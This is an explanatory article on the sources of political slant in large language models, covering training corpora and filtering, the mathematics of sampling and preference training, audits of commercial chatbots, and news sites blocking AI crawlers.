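# Where political slant in language models comes from: training text, fine-tuning data and the portrayal of politicians

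## How a language model is trained and how slant could enter

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token, usually a word or part of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. To write an answer, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, in which a developer runs very large amounts of text through the program and gradually adjusts it to improve its predictions.

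Political leaning, or slant, is a consistent tendency in a model's output to favour one side of political questions, or the politicians of one side. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) note in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* that earlier studies have often found left-leaning or libertarian views in models' output. Finding the cause of a leaning is harder than finding the leaning, because a model is trained in several stages, each with its own data and its own people making choices.

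### From web pages to a chatbot

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The model works through a corpus, a collection of texts assembled for training, and predicts the next token at every position. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) lists news, discussion forums, books and online encyclopedias as typical sources. Many developers keep their corpora private, so the best evidence of the actual proportions comes from the few that publish everything. One of these is the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the data behind each stage of the institute's Olmo 3 models.

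The pretraining mix for Olmo 3 contains 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, make up 76.1% of it, academic PDFs 13.6%, program code 6.9%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks 0.04%. News is not listed separately and is presumably included in the web pages. An earlier corpus from the same line of models, documented in *Dolma* (2024), also contained public-domain books.

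A language model is trained on a small, heavily processed selection of web text. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion web documents. Filtering out spam, adult content, documents of odd length, repetitive text and languages other than English left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. One classifier then sorted these into 24 topics, including politics, and another, trained largely on chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations as examples of quality, scored each document. The team made the share of science and software far larger than it is on the raw web. Within each topic, it dropped the lowest-scoring documents and repeated the best ones up to seven times. Any of these steps could shift the political balance, even though none sorts text by political side, for instance if one side's outlets write in a style that the quality classifier scores highly.

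A shorter stage called midtraining follows, with the same next-token task on more selective data. For Olmo 3 it covers 100 billion tokens, including example instructions and question-and-answer sets that a model generated from Reddit posts (5.9%) and Wikipedia (3.0%). *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes much the same mixture across the field: web crawls, digitised books, human-annotated material and specialised formats. The result is a base model, which continues text. It has not yet been trained as an assistant, although its training data already included some text in the style of an assistant.

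Post-training turns the base model into a chatbot. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it on example inputs paired with desired outputs, such as a user's question and a good reply. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on different texts. In the classic method of preference training, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same prompt and a human labeller marks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a second program that scores answers, and then adjusts the language model towards answers with high scores. The labeller can also be another language model that follows a written rubric. Rafailov and colleagues' own method, DPO, skips the separate reward model and trains on the pairs directly. Olmo 3 goes through supervised fine-tuning,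 then DPO, then reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). According to Ceron and colleagues, the reinforcement learning data for the chat version are mainly mathematics and code.

### Stances and the left-right scale

Much of the research measures stances, meaning support for or opposition to a particular policy, in documents and in models' answers. Ceron and colleagues use "stance" rather than "bias" because people often assume a bias needs correcting. Their measure also accounts for consistency. A model scores near 1 or −1 on a policy if its answers stay on the same side across many rewordings of the question, and near 0 if they switch between agreement and disagreement.

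A model's stances on policies may not match its attitudes to politicians. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) adopts a distinction from earlier work between direct bias, which appears when the prompt names a political person or party, and indirect bias, which appears when it names neither. A model might support a higher minimum wage in every answer and still write about the leaders of both parties in the same tone.

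Researchers usually combine single stances into a political leaning by placing them on a left-right scale. Redistribution and liberal views on matters such as sexual morality and immigration count as left, while free markets and tradition count as right. In many countries, the scale describes differences between parties and politicians quite well, but it describes the general public much less well. Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017), in *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, analysed 229 national samples from 99 nations and found that right-wing cultural views go together with left-wing economic views more often than with right-wing ones. They describe this as a contrast between protection and freedom, with some people wanting both traditional norms and economic protection from the state, and others wanting neither. The pattern typically outweighed left-right alignment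 in post-communist countries, in less developed and socially traditional ones, and among people with little engagement in politics. People who write about politics on the web are probably more engaged than average. If so, the views in a corpus may fit the left-right scale better than those of the population whose language it records.

Using two axes solves part of this problem. The political compass test, an online questionnaire that Feng and colleagues put to language models, turns reactions to 62 statements into an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to 10. But *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which applies the test in 14 languages, cautions that it was designed for Western politics and that the axes may not fit equally well elsewhere. Even within the West, different groups attach different meanings to the economic and the cultural divide, as Gidron and Tichelbaecker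 (2025) found in *The European Ideological Space in Voters' Own Words* when they asked citizens of ten democracies open-ended questions. According to *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), the political bias of models also depends on the questionnaire used to measure it.

When Ceron and colleagues sort training documents into left, right and neutral, the neutral class includes both centrist texts and texts with no political content. They accept this as a simplification, since centrism is also an ideology. In their example, a description of a country's tax system reads as plain information, but it arguably becomes ideological if the writer shifts the emphasis slightly towards the system's inefficiencies. Human experts find it hard to separate informative texts from ideological ones consistently.

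### A leaning, an error and a poor mirror

A political leaning is different from a factual error, though the two are easily confused. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population hold it. A chatbot that names the wrong winner of an election has made an error, whichever party benefits. The question of whether the state should raise the minimum wage has several reasonable answers, so a chatbot that always gives the same one has a leaning but has made no factual error. A model whose mistakes always favor one party has both problems.

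A political leaning is also different from a failure to mirror the public. Under Sorensen and colleagues' strict definition, a model mirrors a chosen population if, for a given question, it is as likely to give each response as the members of that population are. Suppose 70% of a country's people support a policy. A model that supports it in 70% of its answers mirrors that public but favours one side. If the model instead split its answers evenly, it would favour neither side but would mirror the public poorly. The definition also can't be applied until someone names the population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) requires any such claim to name one, whether it is a whole population, a country or a subgroup. There is no obvious choice for a chatbot with users all over the world.

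It is also far from obvious that a model should mirror what people believe. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception held by half of all people. A good model should recognize the misconception, but it should certainly not assert it in half of its answers. Sorensen and colleagues raise a similar worry about opinions that are common and harmful. The idea of a mirror is still useful, because pretraining produces something close to a mirror of the corpus.

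### Why text in a 60/40 split gives answers in a 60/40 split

During pretraining the model pays a penalty at each position equal to −log q, where q is the probability it had given to the token that actually came next. The average of this penalty is the cross-entropy, and training pushes it down. Suppose that in some context the corpus continues with "support" 60% of the time and with "oppose" 40% of the time. These numbers, like all the others in this example and the next, are invented. If the model gives "support" the probability q, its average penalty is

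−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q).

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), so q = 0.6. With natural logarithms, the penalty there is 0.673. Evening out the proportions by giving each word 50% raises the penalty to 0.693. Exaggerating them by giving "support" 90% raises it to 0.984, because each "oppose" in the corpus then adds a large penalty. The penalty is therefore lowest when the model matches the proportions in the corpus.

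Whether the answers keep those proportions depends on how the program picks its words. If it samples each token at random according to the probabilities, about 60 answers in 100 will be "support". If it always takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, all 100 will be "support". In *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, Trauger and Tewari (2025) prove more generally that once next-token prediction has converged to the true distribution of the text, random sampling reproduces that distribution, and no deterministic procedure can do so unless the text itself allows no variation.

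Most chatbots fall between the two, depending on a setting called temperature. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a temperature of 1 keeps the learned proportions, while values near zero approach greedy decoding. For the 60/40 split, a temperature of 0.5 gives 69/31 and a temperature of 0.25 gives 84/16. A modest majority in the text can therefore become nearly unanimous in the answers without further training.

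The argument is sound, but it makes the demanding assumption that there is plenty of data and a model with the capacity to fit them. The model also learns the proportions found in similar contexts, which may differ a good deal from the overall share of left-wing and right-wing documents in the corpus. Its answers to a question phrased like an opinion poll, for example, reflect the text that followed such phrasing in the training data. Text is also weighted by volume, so a person who posts a thousand times counts a thousand times as much as one who posts once, and a document that the developer repeats seven times counts seven times as much as it otherwise would. Observation supports a weaker version of the theory. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), base models are "somewhat" aligned with the distribution of opinions in their pretraining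 data.

Supervised fine-tuning works the same way, on a much smaller set of texts. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) describes this training as bringing the model as close as possible to the distribution of the training set. If nearly all the example replies to policy questions are refusals to take sides, the model will tend to refuse too, whatever it learned from web pages.

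### What a reward does to the split

Preference training has a different optimum. The developer wants high rewards but also wants the model to stay near its starting point, since a reward model is reliable only for answers of the kind it learned from. The usual objective is therefore the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones (the Kullback-Leibler divergence). The number β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give the solution, which was already known from earlier work:

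new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the results are rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the old model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence. When two answers are compared, the rescaling cancels out, so the new odds are the old odds times exp(reward gap / β).

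Suppose the model in the invented example starts by answering "support" 60% of the time and "oppose" 40% of the time, which is odds of 1.5. If "support" earns 0.5 more reward than "oppose" and β is 0.25, the odds grow by a factor of e², or 7.39, to about 11.1. "Support" then makes up about 92% of the answers.

The reward gap behind this shift is small. Developers commonly fit rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a labeller prefers the first answer is 1/(1 + exp(−gap)). A gap of 0.5 corresponds to labellers who choose "support" in 62% of comparisons. In the example, text that favours "support" 60/40 and labellers who favour it 62/38 produce a chatbot that favours it 92/8. The size of the shift depends on the penalty weight β, as the same example shows with other values.

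| β | Factor on the odds | Share of "support" answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 7.39 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 99.6% |

When β is very large, the model hardly changes from its starting point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that as β approaches zero, the model gives only the answers with the highest reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls the extreme case, in which the developer drops the penalty, preference collapse. The model then gives the top-scoring answer every time, and its answers don't reflect the preferences of the minority of labellers at all.

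The formula does not inherently favour the left, the right or the majority. If the labellers lean the other way by the same amount, so that "oppose" earns 0.5 more, the share of "support" falls from 60% to 17%. A gap of only 0.1 in favour of "oppose", meaning labellers choose it 52.5% of the time, is enough to bring the model to an even split. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that whether the optimum is more concentrated than human answers depends on the reward, the starting model and the human answers used for comparison. Because the formula multiplies the earlier model's probabilities, an answer that model never gives stays at zero however high its reward. Real training only approximates the optimum, so these figures describe where the objective pushes a model rather than how any actual chatbot behaves.

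The reward gap could also come from labellers' taste in style rather than politics, since they may prefer answers that are polite, cautious or well organised. If the model happens to write its "support" answers that way more often, those answers receive higher rewards, and training reinforces the stance along with the style.

### Where slant could enter

A chatbot might support a policy in 92% of its answers for several reasons. Its training text might have been split 92/8, with nothing later shifting the balance. Or the text might have been split 60/40, and either the labellers were split 62/38 or the operator set the temperature to about 0.17. Each cause would need a different remedy, but they all produce the same answers, so testing the finished chatbot alone cannot show which one is responsible.

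Slant could first enter through the choice of training text, which depends on the sites a crawler reaches, the languages and topics the developer keeps, the text a filter discards and the text repeated in the mix. Feng and colleagues found that the older BERT models were more socially conservative than the GPT series. They suggest this may be because the BERT models were trained largely on books and later models mostly on web text, but they did not test this explanation separately.

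Two corpora can draw on the same kinds of sources in the same proportions and still differ in the political stances of their documents, so measuring those stances requires reading and classifying the documents themselves. Ceron and colleagues did this for several open corpora and found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in each. Such a count cannot by itself establish that the documents caused a model's leaning. Testing that requires changing the text and training again.

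In post-training, slant could enter through the answers developers reward. Developers write the example replies and the instructions for labellers, and they decide whether a good answer to a political question takes a side, lists several views or declines. A rule against taking sides could weaken a leaning the model learned from its training text, while a rule that favours a certain tone could accidentally strengthen it.

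The choice of labellers also matters, because different people following the same instructions produce different labels. Korbak and colleagues note that most studies up to 2022 recruited their paid online labellers from the United States alone, or from the United States and Southeast Asia, and that these workers may not share the preferences of the general population. They also disagree with each other. Pairs of labellers agreed on 68% of comparisons in one of these studies and 72% in another. The same concern applies when people label texts to train programs that detect hate speech or misinformation.

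The last way slant could enter is through coverage of politicians rather than policies. A corpus contains years of coverage of particular politicians, some of it admiring and much of it hostile. A model can associate a name with the tone of the sentences around it (its valence), even if the corpus is evenly divided on every policy. *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025) finds that models rate the sentiment towards politicians differently depending on the politicians' alignment, with the most negative ratings for the far right. Unequal coverage could contribute to such gaps, as could the scarcity of text about politicians the press rarely mentions. To separate the effect of a name from the effect of what a text says about the politician, a researcher has to hold the text fixed and change only the name.

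## What audits of finished models find

An audit gives questions or writing tasks to a model as released and looks for patterns in its answers. In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six models about American politics and sorted their answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. The left-only share was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. It was 50% even for Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as built on conservative principles. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave arguments from both sides in 93% of its answers.

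The Post limited each answer to 30 words, according to *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, AInauten's summary of the Post's article. This probably made the answers more one-sided than they would be in an ordinary chat, because it left little room for a second point of view. The limit can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemini presented both sides within it.

The labels "left" and "right" also need some care. The Decoder points out that the right-leaning position on some of the topics conflicts with scientific consensus, so a one-sided answer there may be correct. The death penalty is a different kind of question, and GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both argued one-sidedly against it, although Gallup has found for decades that most Americans support it.

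A larger test from the autumn of 2026 found less slant. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that researchers had six models write about 107 Swedish political issues in 77 kinds of task, from analyses to opinion pieces and social media posts. The models produced just over 148,000 texts, or about three for each combination of model, issue and task. The researchers classified each text as for, against or neutral on the issue, then compared the results with the parties' positions in that year's election campaign. The models favoured no single party, and most were near the middle of Swedish politics. Grok deviated clearly on migration, crime and gender.

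GPT stood out for its neutral and balanced texts in the Swedish test but was the most one-sided model in the Post's test. The tests differ in country, task and answer length, and perhaps in the version of GPT, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. The country could explain some of the gap. For example, GPT-5.5 backed a single-payer health system, which counts as left-wing in the United States but would hardly separate one Swedish party from another.

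### Models on the same scale as voters and politicians

The earliest audits gave chatbots online political quizzes. Brookings' *The politics of AI* describes one in which researchers in Munich and Hamburg concluded that ChatGPT had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation". Later quizzes have given fairly stable results. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave such quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed much in response to the shift in Washington politics.

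Quizzes are limited because their writers decide where the centre lies. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, avoided this by asking 43 models questions that people had already answered. They told each model to act as a member of Congress and vote on 1,221 bills, as a Supreme Court justice and rule on 1,749 cases, and as a voter and answer 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 Americans. They then used standard statistical methods from political science to place models and people on common scales. For voters, the scale is the single weighted combination of answers that best spreads the respondents out. It captures 32% of the variation in the answers, so it misses much of what voters think.

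The results depend heavily on the comparison group. Compared with members of Congress, the models spanned nearly the whole gap between the two parties on the main partisan dimension, though they were more liberal on civil rights. Compared with Supreme Court justices, every model was to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. Compared with voters, every model was on the Democratic side, and the most liberal ones, including GPT-4o, were well to the left of the average strong Democrat. The left-to-right ranking of the models also depends on the task. GLM 5 Turbo was one of the most conservative models when it voted on bills and one of the most liberal when it answered the voter survey, while Phi 3.5 MoE showed the opposite pattern.

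Aldahoul and colleagues also used the voter survey to compare positions issue by issue. About half of the models' positions on individual issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. On healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare, a large majority of models were more liberal than strong Democrats. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most fell between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing.

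Aldahoul and colleagues measured how consistent the positions are by coding each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1 and computing the variance of the 46 codes. If a share p of the answers is liberal, the variance is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 for an even split and 0 if all the answers fall on one side. The median voter had a variance of 0.79, which corresponds to a split of about 73 to 27. Strong partisans averaged 0.61 (about 81 to 19) and the models 0.60 (about 82 to 18). On the survey, the models were therefore about as consistent as strong partisans and more consistent than the median voter.

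This fits awkwardly with another claim in the same work, that models look moderate overall because their strong positions on different issues cancel out, as they do for many moderate voters. The cancelling is much clearer in the votes on bills and court cases, where variance measures how often a model switched between the Republican majority's side and the Democratic majority's. The median model's variance was 0.66 on bills and 0.99, almost an even split, on cases. Aldahoul and colleagues' explanation is that the text of a bill or case seldom makes clear which side is the conservative one. If so, models may switch sides because they fail to recognise the politics of a question rather than because they are moderate.

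The researchers set the temperature to zero, which may also make the models look more partisan than they are. At that setting, a model that puts 55% probability on the liberal answer to each of 46 questions would give 46 liberal answers. The survey is therefore better evidence of the direction of a model's slant than of its strength.

### Judging what models write

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose from a list of answers, so many audits now examine longer texts. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) combined four measures, three of them based on free text, to assess 20 chat models.

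The most unusual measure compares the models' vocabulary with that of Congress. Rozado took speeches from 2010 to 2022 and picked out the 1,000 two-word phrases most typical of each party, such as "gun violence" and "minimum wage" for Democrats and "southern border" and "tax increases" for Republicans. He then counted these phrases in thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures that the models had written, and computed

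score = D(model, Democrats) − D(model, Republicans).

D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sources use the phrases in the same proportions and grows as the proportions differ. A negative score means that a model writes more like a Democrat, and all 20 chat models had negative scores. As a check, Rozado applied the method to a million articles from 48 news outlets, and the scores had a correlation of 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' politics. The method therefore sorts outlets well, but it is less certain that a score of zero means neutral. Rozado suggests that the Democratic phrases may simply be more common in everyday English. A model that he trained to be right-wing scored only slightly on the Republican side, which suggests that he may be right.

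For the second measure, each chat model wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics, and another language model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled them as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. Left-leaning views predominated for every chat model. The third measure was the tone of the models' comments on 290 public figures, which was warmer on average for those left of centre. For the fourth, each model took three online political tests ten times. On average, the chat models scored left of centre on both the economic and the social axis.

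Agreement among four such different methods is better evidence of a left lean than any one of them alone. The combined ranking shows only how the models compare with each other, not how far each is from the centre, because Rozado rescaled each measure by its average and spread before combining them. He also notes that a different mix of methods might produce a different order.

Rozado wrote the prompts himself, but a liberal leaning also appears when the questions come from real users. Aldahoul and colleagues found 1,019 political conversations in a large collection of ChatGPT logs, sent the users' questions to five newer models and had three other language models judge the answers. Between 64% and 80% of the newer models' answers were neutral, as were 81% of the original GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers. Among the rest, liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones for every model. The gap was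 about 6 percentage points for the original answers, 7 for Grok 4.1 Fast, 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 23.5 for Mistral Large 3.

The judges in that test are a weak point. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also applied the label "conservative" in ways few conservatives would accept. They gave it to Grok's answers in 59% of the conversations about alternate histories involving the Nazis, and those answers make up roughly a third of all the answers that gave Grok its relatively conservative profile.

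Audits can also rely on users' judgments. Harrison (2025) reports that Andrew Hall of Stanford's business school and two coauthors asked Americans to rate chatbots' answers on contentious topics. Republicans and Democrats both saw a left-leaning slant. The Democrats' ratings are much stronger evidence of slant than the Republicans', because a rater's own views affect where the middle seems to lie.

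### The developers' own tests

Developers define political bias more by how a model treats users and their requests than by where it falls on a left-right scale. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. The neutral prompt about the border is a question about its role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one includes the claim that the country is "being invaded". A grading model checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side of a question that has several legitimate ones, and refusing to answer without good reason.

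The scores run from 0 to 1, with lower scores better. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias appeared mainly in response to charged prompts, and charged liberal prompts produced more of it than charged conservative ones. Models that lean left would be expected to show this pattern, but the score counts faults in either direction, so it doesn't measure which way a model leans. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The company acknowledges that most people ask ChatGPT about other things, so the figure is weak evidence of how often answers to political questions are biased.

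Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses paired prompts that ask for the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as an argument for the Democrats' healthcare policy and one for the Republicans'. A model is even-handed if both replies show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies to 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Refusals ranged from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the opposing view most often, in 46% of replies.

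Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to grade its competitors' models, but the evidence that this led to favouritism is weak. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. Their verdicts differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies in which one was pleasant and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The set-up may have affected the results more than the choice of grader did. Claude ran with its usual system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, and Anthropic had recently added instructions about political balance to it. GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt.

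The table compares four families of models on three audits: Rozado's ranking of 20 models (1 is the least slanted), Anthropic's paired prompts, and the Washington Post's test.

| Family | Rank in Rozado's audit | Even-handed in Anthropic's test | Only left-leaning arguments in the Post's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 19 (1.5 Pro) | 97% (2.5 Pro) | 7% (3.1 Pro) |
| Grok | 2 (Beta) | 96% (4) | 40% (4.3) |
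| Claude | 6 (3.5 Sonnet) | 95% (Opus 4.1) | 43% (Opus 4.8) |
| GPT | 17 (GPT-4o) | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |

The families rank in the same order in the last two columns, but the numbers measure different things. A model can write equally good essays for both sides on request and still take the left-wing side when a user asks a short question without naming a side. Grok and Claude seem to do roughly this. Gemini went from nearly the most slanted model in Rozado's ranking to the most balanced in both later tests, so a family's reputation from one version may be badly out of date by the next.

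Scores on the paired prompts are now close to the maximum. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that Anthropic announced a score of 99% for its Claude 5.5 models in October 2026. The site ran its own 36 pairs through two of those models, and an outside judge passed between 34 and 36. With so few pairs, 34 passes are compatible with a true rate from about 82% to 98%. Political even-handedness has also become a standard check before release. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section on it.

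### Whether the wording decides the answer

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger and colleagues, 2024) is a well-known statement of the main objection to questionnaires. A model that has to pick from fixed answers may change its choice when the wording changes, in which case the result reflects the form of the question more than any stable leaning. Aldahoul and colleagues found an extreme case in the base version of Mistral Nemo, which answered "support" to every policy when that option came first and "oppose" to every policy when the order was reversed. A single run of the survey would have given the model a political profile it did not have.

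Later audits therefore vary the wording and count how many answers change. Aldahoul and colleagues repeated their voter survey with different verbs in the instruction, without the instruction to act as a voter, and with a request to answer "as an LLM". They measured agreement with the original answers by Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa averaged about 0.7 for the first two kinds of change and above 0.6 for the third. The paper describes the positions as "essentially invariant" to the choice of verb, which is too strong. If a model supports half of the policies, chance agreement is 50%, and a kappa of 0.7 means that 15% of its answers changed. That is enough to make a single answer unreliable, but not to turn a clearly left-leaning model into a centrist one. The averages also exclude ten of the 43 models, which did not take a side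 often enough under every wording, so whether they had a measurable position depended on the wording.

A test from July 2026 produced similar findings. According to the Russian news report *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* (Antipov, 2026), researchers gave 16 leading models the same political test dozens of times, and changing the order and wording of the questions barely affected the results.

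OpenAI and Rozado also criticise fixed-choice tests for covering only a narrow part of what people do with chatbots. Free-text audits address that criticism, but their texts have to be judged, now usually by another language model. If that model leans left, it may rate left-leaning text as neutral and understate the slant. Ratings by users of both parties don't depend on such a model, so their agreement with the other methods is stronger evidence. Together, the audits make it hard to dismiss a moderate left lean on American questions as an artefact of wording, although its size varies greatly with the model and the test.

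### What an audit cannot trace

An audit cannot separate the effects of training text and post-training, and any instructions the model receives during the test also affect the result. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained its models towards traits such as answering so that nobody could identify them as conservative or liberal, and it reports that the system prompt also makes a substantial difference. The Post tested the models through the developers' programming interfaces, so Claude presumably answered without the system prompt used in the Claude app. Web search can also shape an answer, whatever the model learned in training. According to Anthropic's *Election safeguards update*, Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of test questions about the 2026 midterms.

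Auditors still offer explanations, and some are plausible. The Decoder suggests that Grok leans left on many topics because xAI trained it on the same data as other chatbots, or on their outputs. In the Post's test, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, and The Decoder infers a deliberate intervention because the position matches Musk's own. Both explanations fit the answers, but so would others. For example, xAI could have used different labellers or training examples for trans rights.

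Rozado considers whether the training text could be the source of the models' leaning. Studies have found a left lean in Wikipedia and more left-leaning than right-leaning people among journalists and academics, and developers use text from all three sources. This text is probably a small part of a typical corpus, but Rozado argues that thequantity that matters is its share of the political text. The largest developers do not publish the data needed to calculate that share, and he leaves the origin of the leaning open.

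## What the training text contains

Rozado had no figure for the balance of left and right in the political text that models learn from. Researchers can estimate it for models whose developers publish their data, and in every published count, left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones. The size of the gap is less certain, and it is harder than it looks to show that a model's answers follow its own training text.

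### Which news sites let the crawlers in

Most open corpora begin with Common Crawl, which has collected web pages since 2008. Its operators deliberately leave the collection uncurated, so it includes shop pages, personal blogs and scripted news from state media. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) report in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* that filtered versions of Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the training text for GPT-3 and for Meta's original Llama model.

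A website owner can ask companies not to crawl the site by naming their crawlers in a file called robots.txt. Many owners began doing this after August 2023, when OpenAI announced that its crawler, GPTBot, would follow such requests. Compliance is voluntary, but tests have found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl do comply.

Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*, reports that 79% of almost 100 leading British and American news sites block at least one training crawler. Search Engine Journal breaks the same survey down by crawler: 75% of the sites block Common Crawl's, 62% block GPTBot and 46% block the one that gathers text for Google's Gemini. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a 2026 count by the news industry's standards body, IPTC, gives a lower figure of 41.3% for Common Crawl's crawler, probably because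 it covers a wider mix of sites.

Blocking differs a good deal by political leaning. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets and sorted the outlets by their ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses outlets' politics and accuracy. They also sorted about 15,200 websites of all kinds by audience, using an earlier study that matched Twitter accounts to American voter registrations and recorded which sites Democrats and Republicans shared. The table gives the share of each group that blocked GPTBot in 2025.

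| Sorted by | Left | Neutral or balanced | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the outlet | 19.6% | 58.0% | 4.1% |
| Politics of the audience | 7.3% | 18.5% | 7.0% |

On both measures, the blocks mainly remove outlets in the political middle. On one measure, they also tilt what remains to the right. If a developer obeys the blocks, 80.4% of the left-leaning outlets and 95.9% of the right-leaning ones stay available, so a pool that started with equal numbers of each would end up with 84 left-leaning outlets for every 100 right-leaning ones. The audience measure implies almost no change in this balance. These figures are counts of sites rather than of text, and the most popular sites, which probably publish more than most, block more often.

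The blocks also lower the average reliability of the available news. GPTBot is blocked by 55.4% of the outlets rated high for factual reporting and 3.7% of those rated low. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler in robots.txt, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

So far, sites that block crawlers seem to have had a modest effect on training corpora. In FineWeb, a large filtered version of Common Crawl, the share of text from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. These are presumably percentages of the text from sites whose audience is known. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't attribute the rise to blocking. Text collected before a site began blocking also stays in the archive. More than a fifth of the pre-2024 text in FineWeb's educational subset came from sites that, by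 August 2025, no longer let Common Crawl fetch the same pages.

Private deals also affect which news sites the largest developers can crawl. The Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, The Times, Bild, the Washington Post and Le Monde all allow OpenAI's crawlers but block others, in line with licensing agreements. Two companies that start from the same public web can therefore collect different news.

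### What quality filters prefer

Developers then filter the collected pages for quality. Around 2020, they often trained filters to recognise text that resembled Wikipedia, books and news. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter used for GPT-3 and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. It favoured articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. The filter had no explicit rule about politics, but urban and highly educated areas in the United States also tend to vote Democratic, so favouring their writing could also favour some of their political views.

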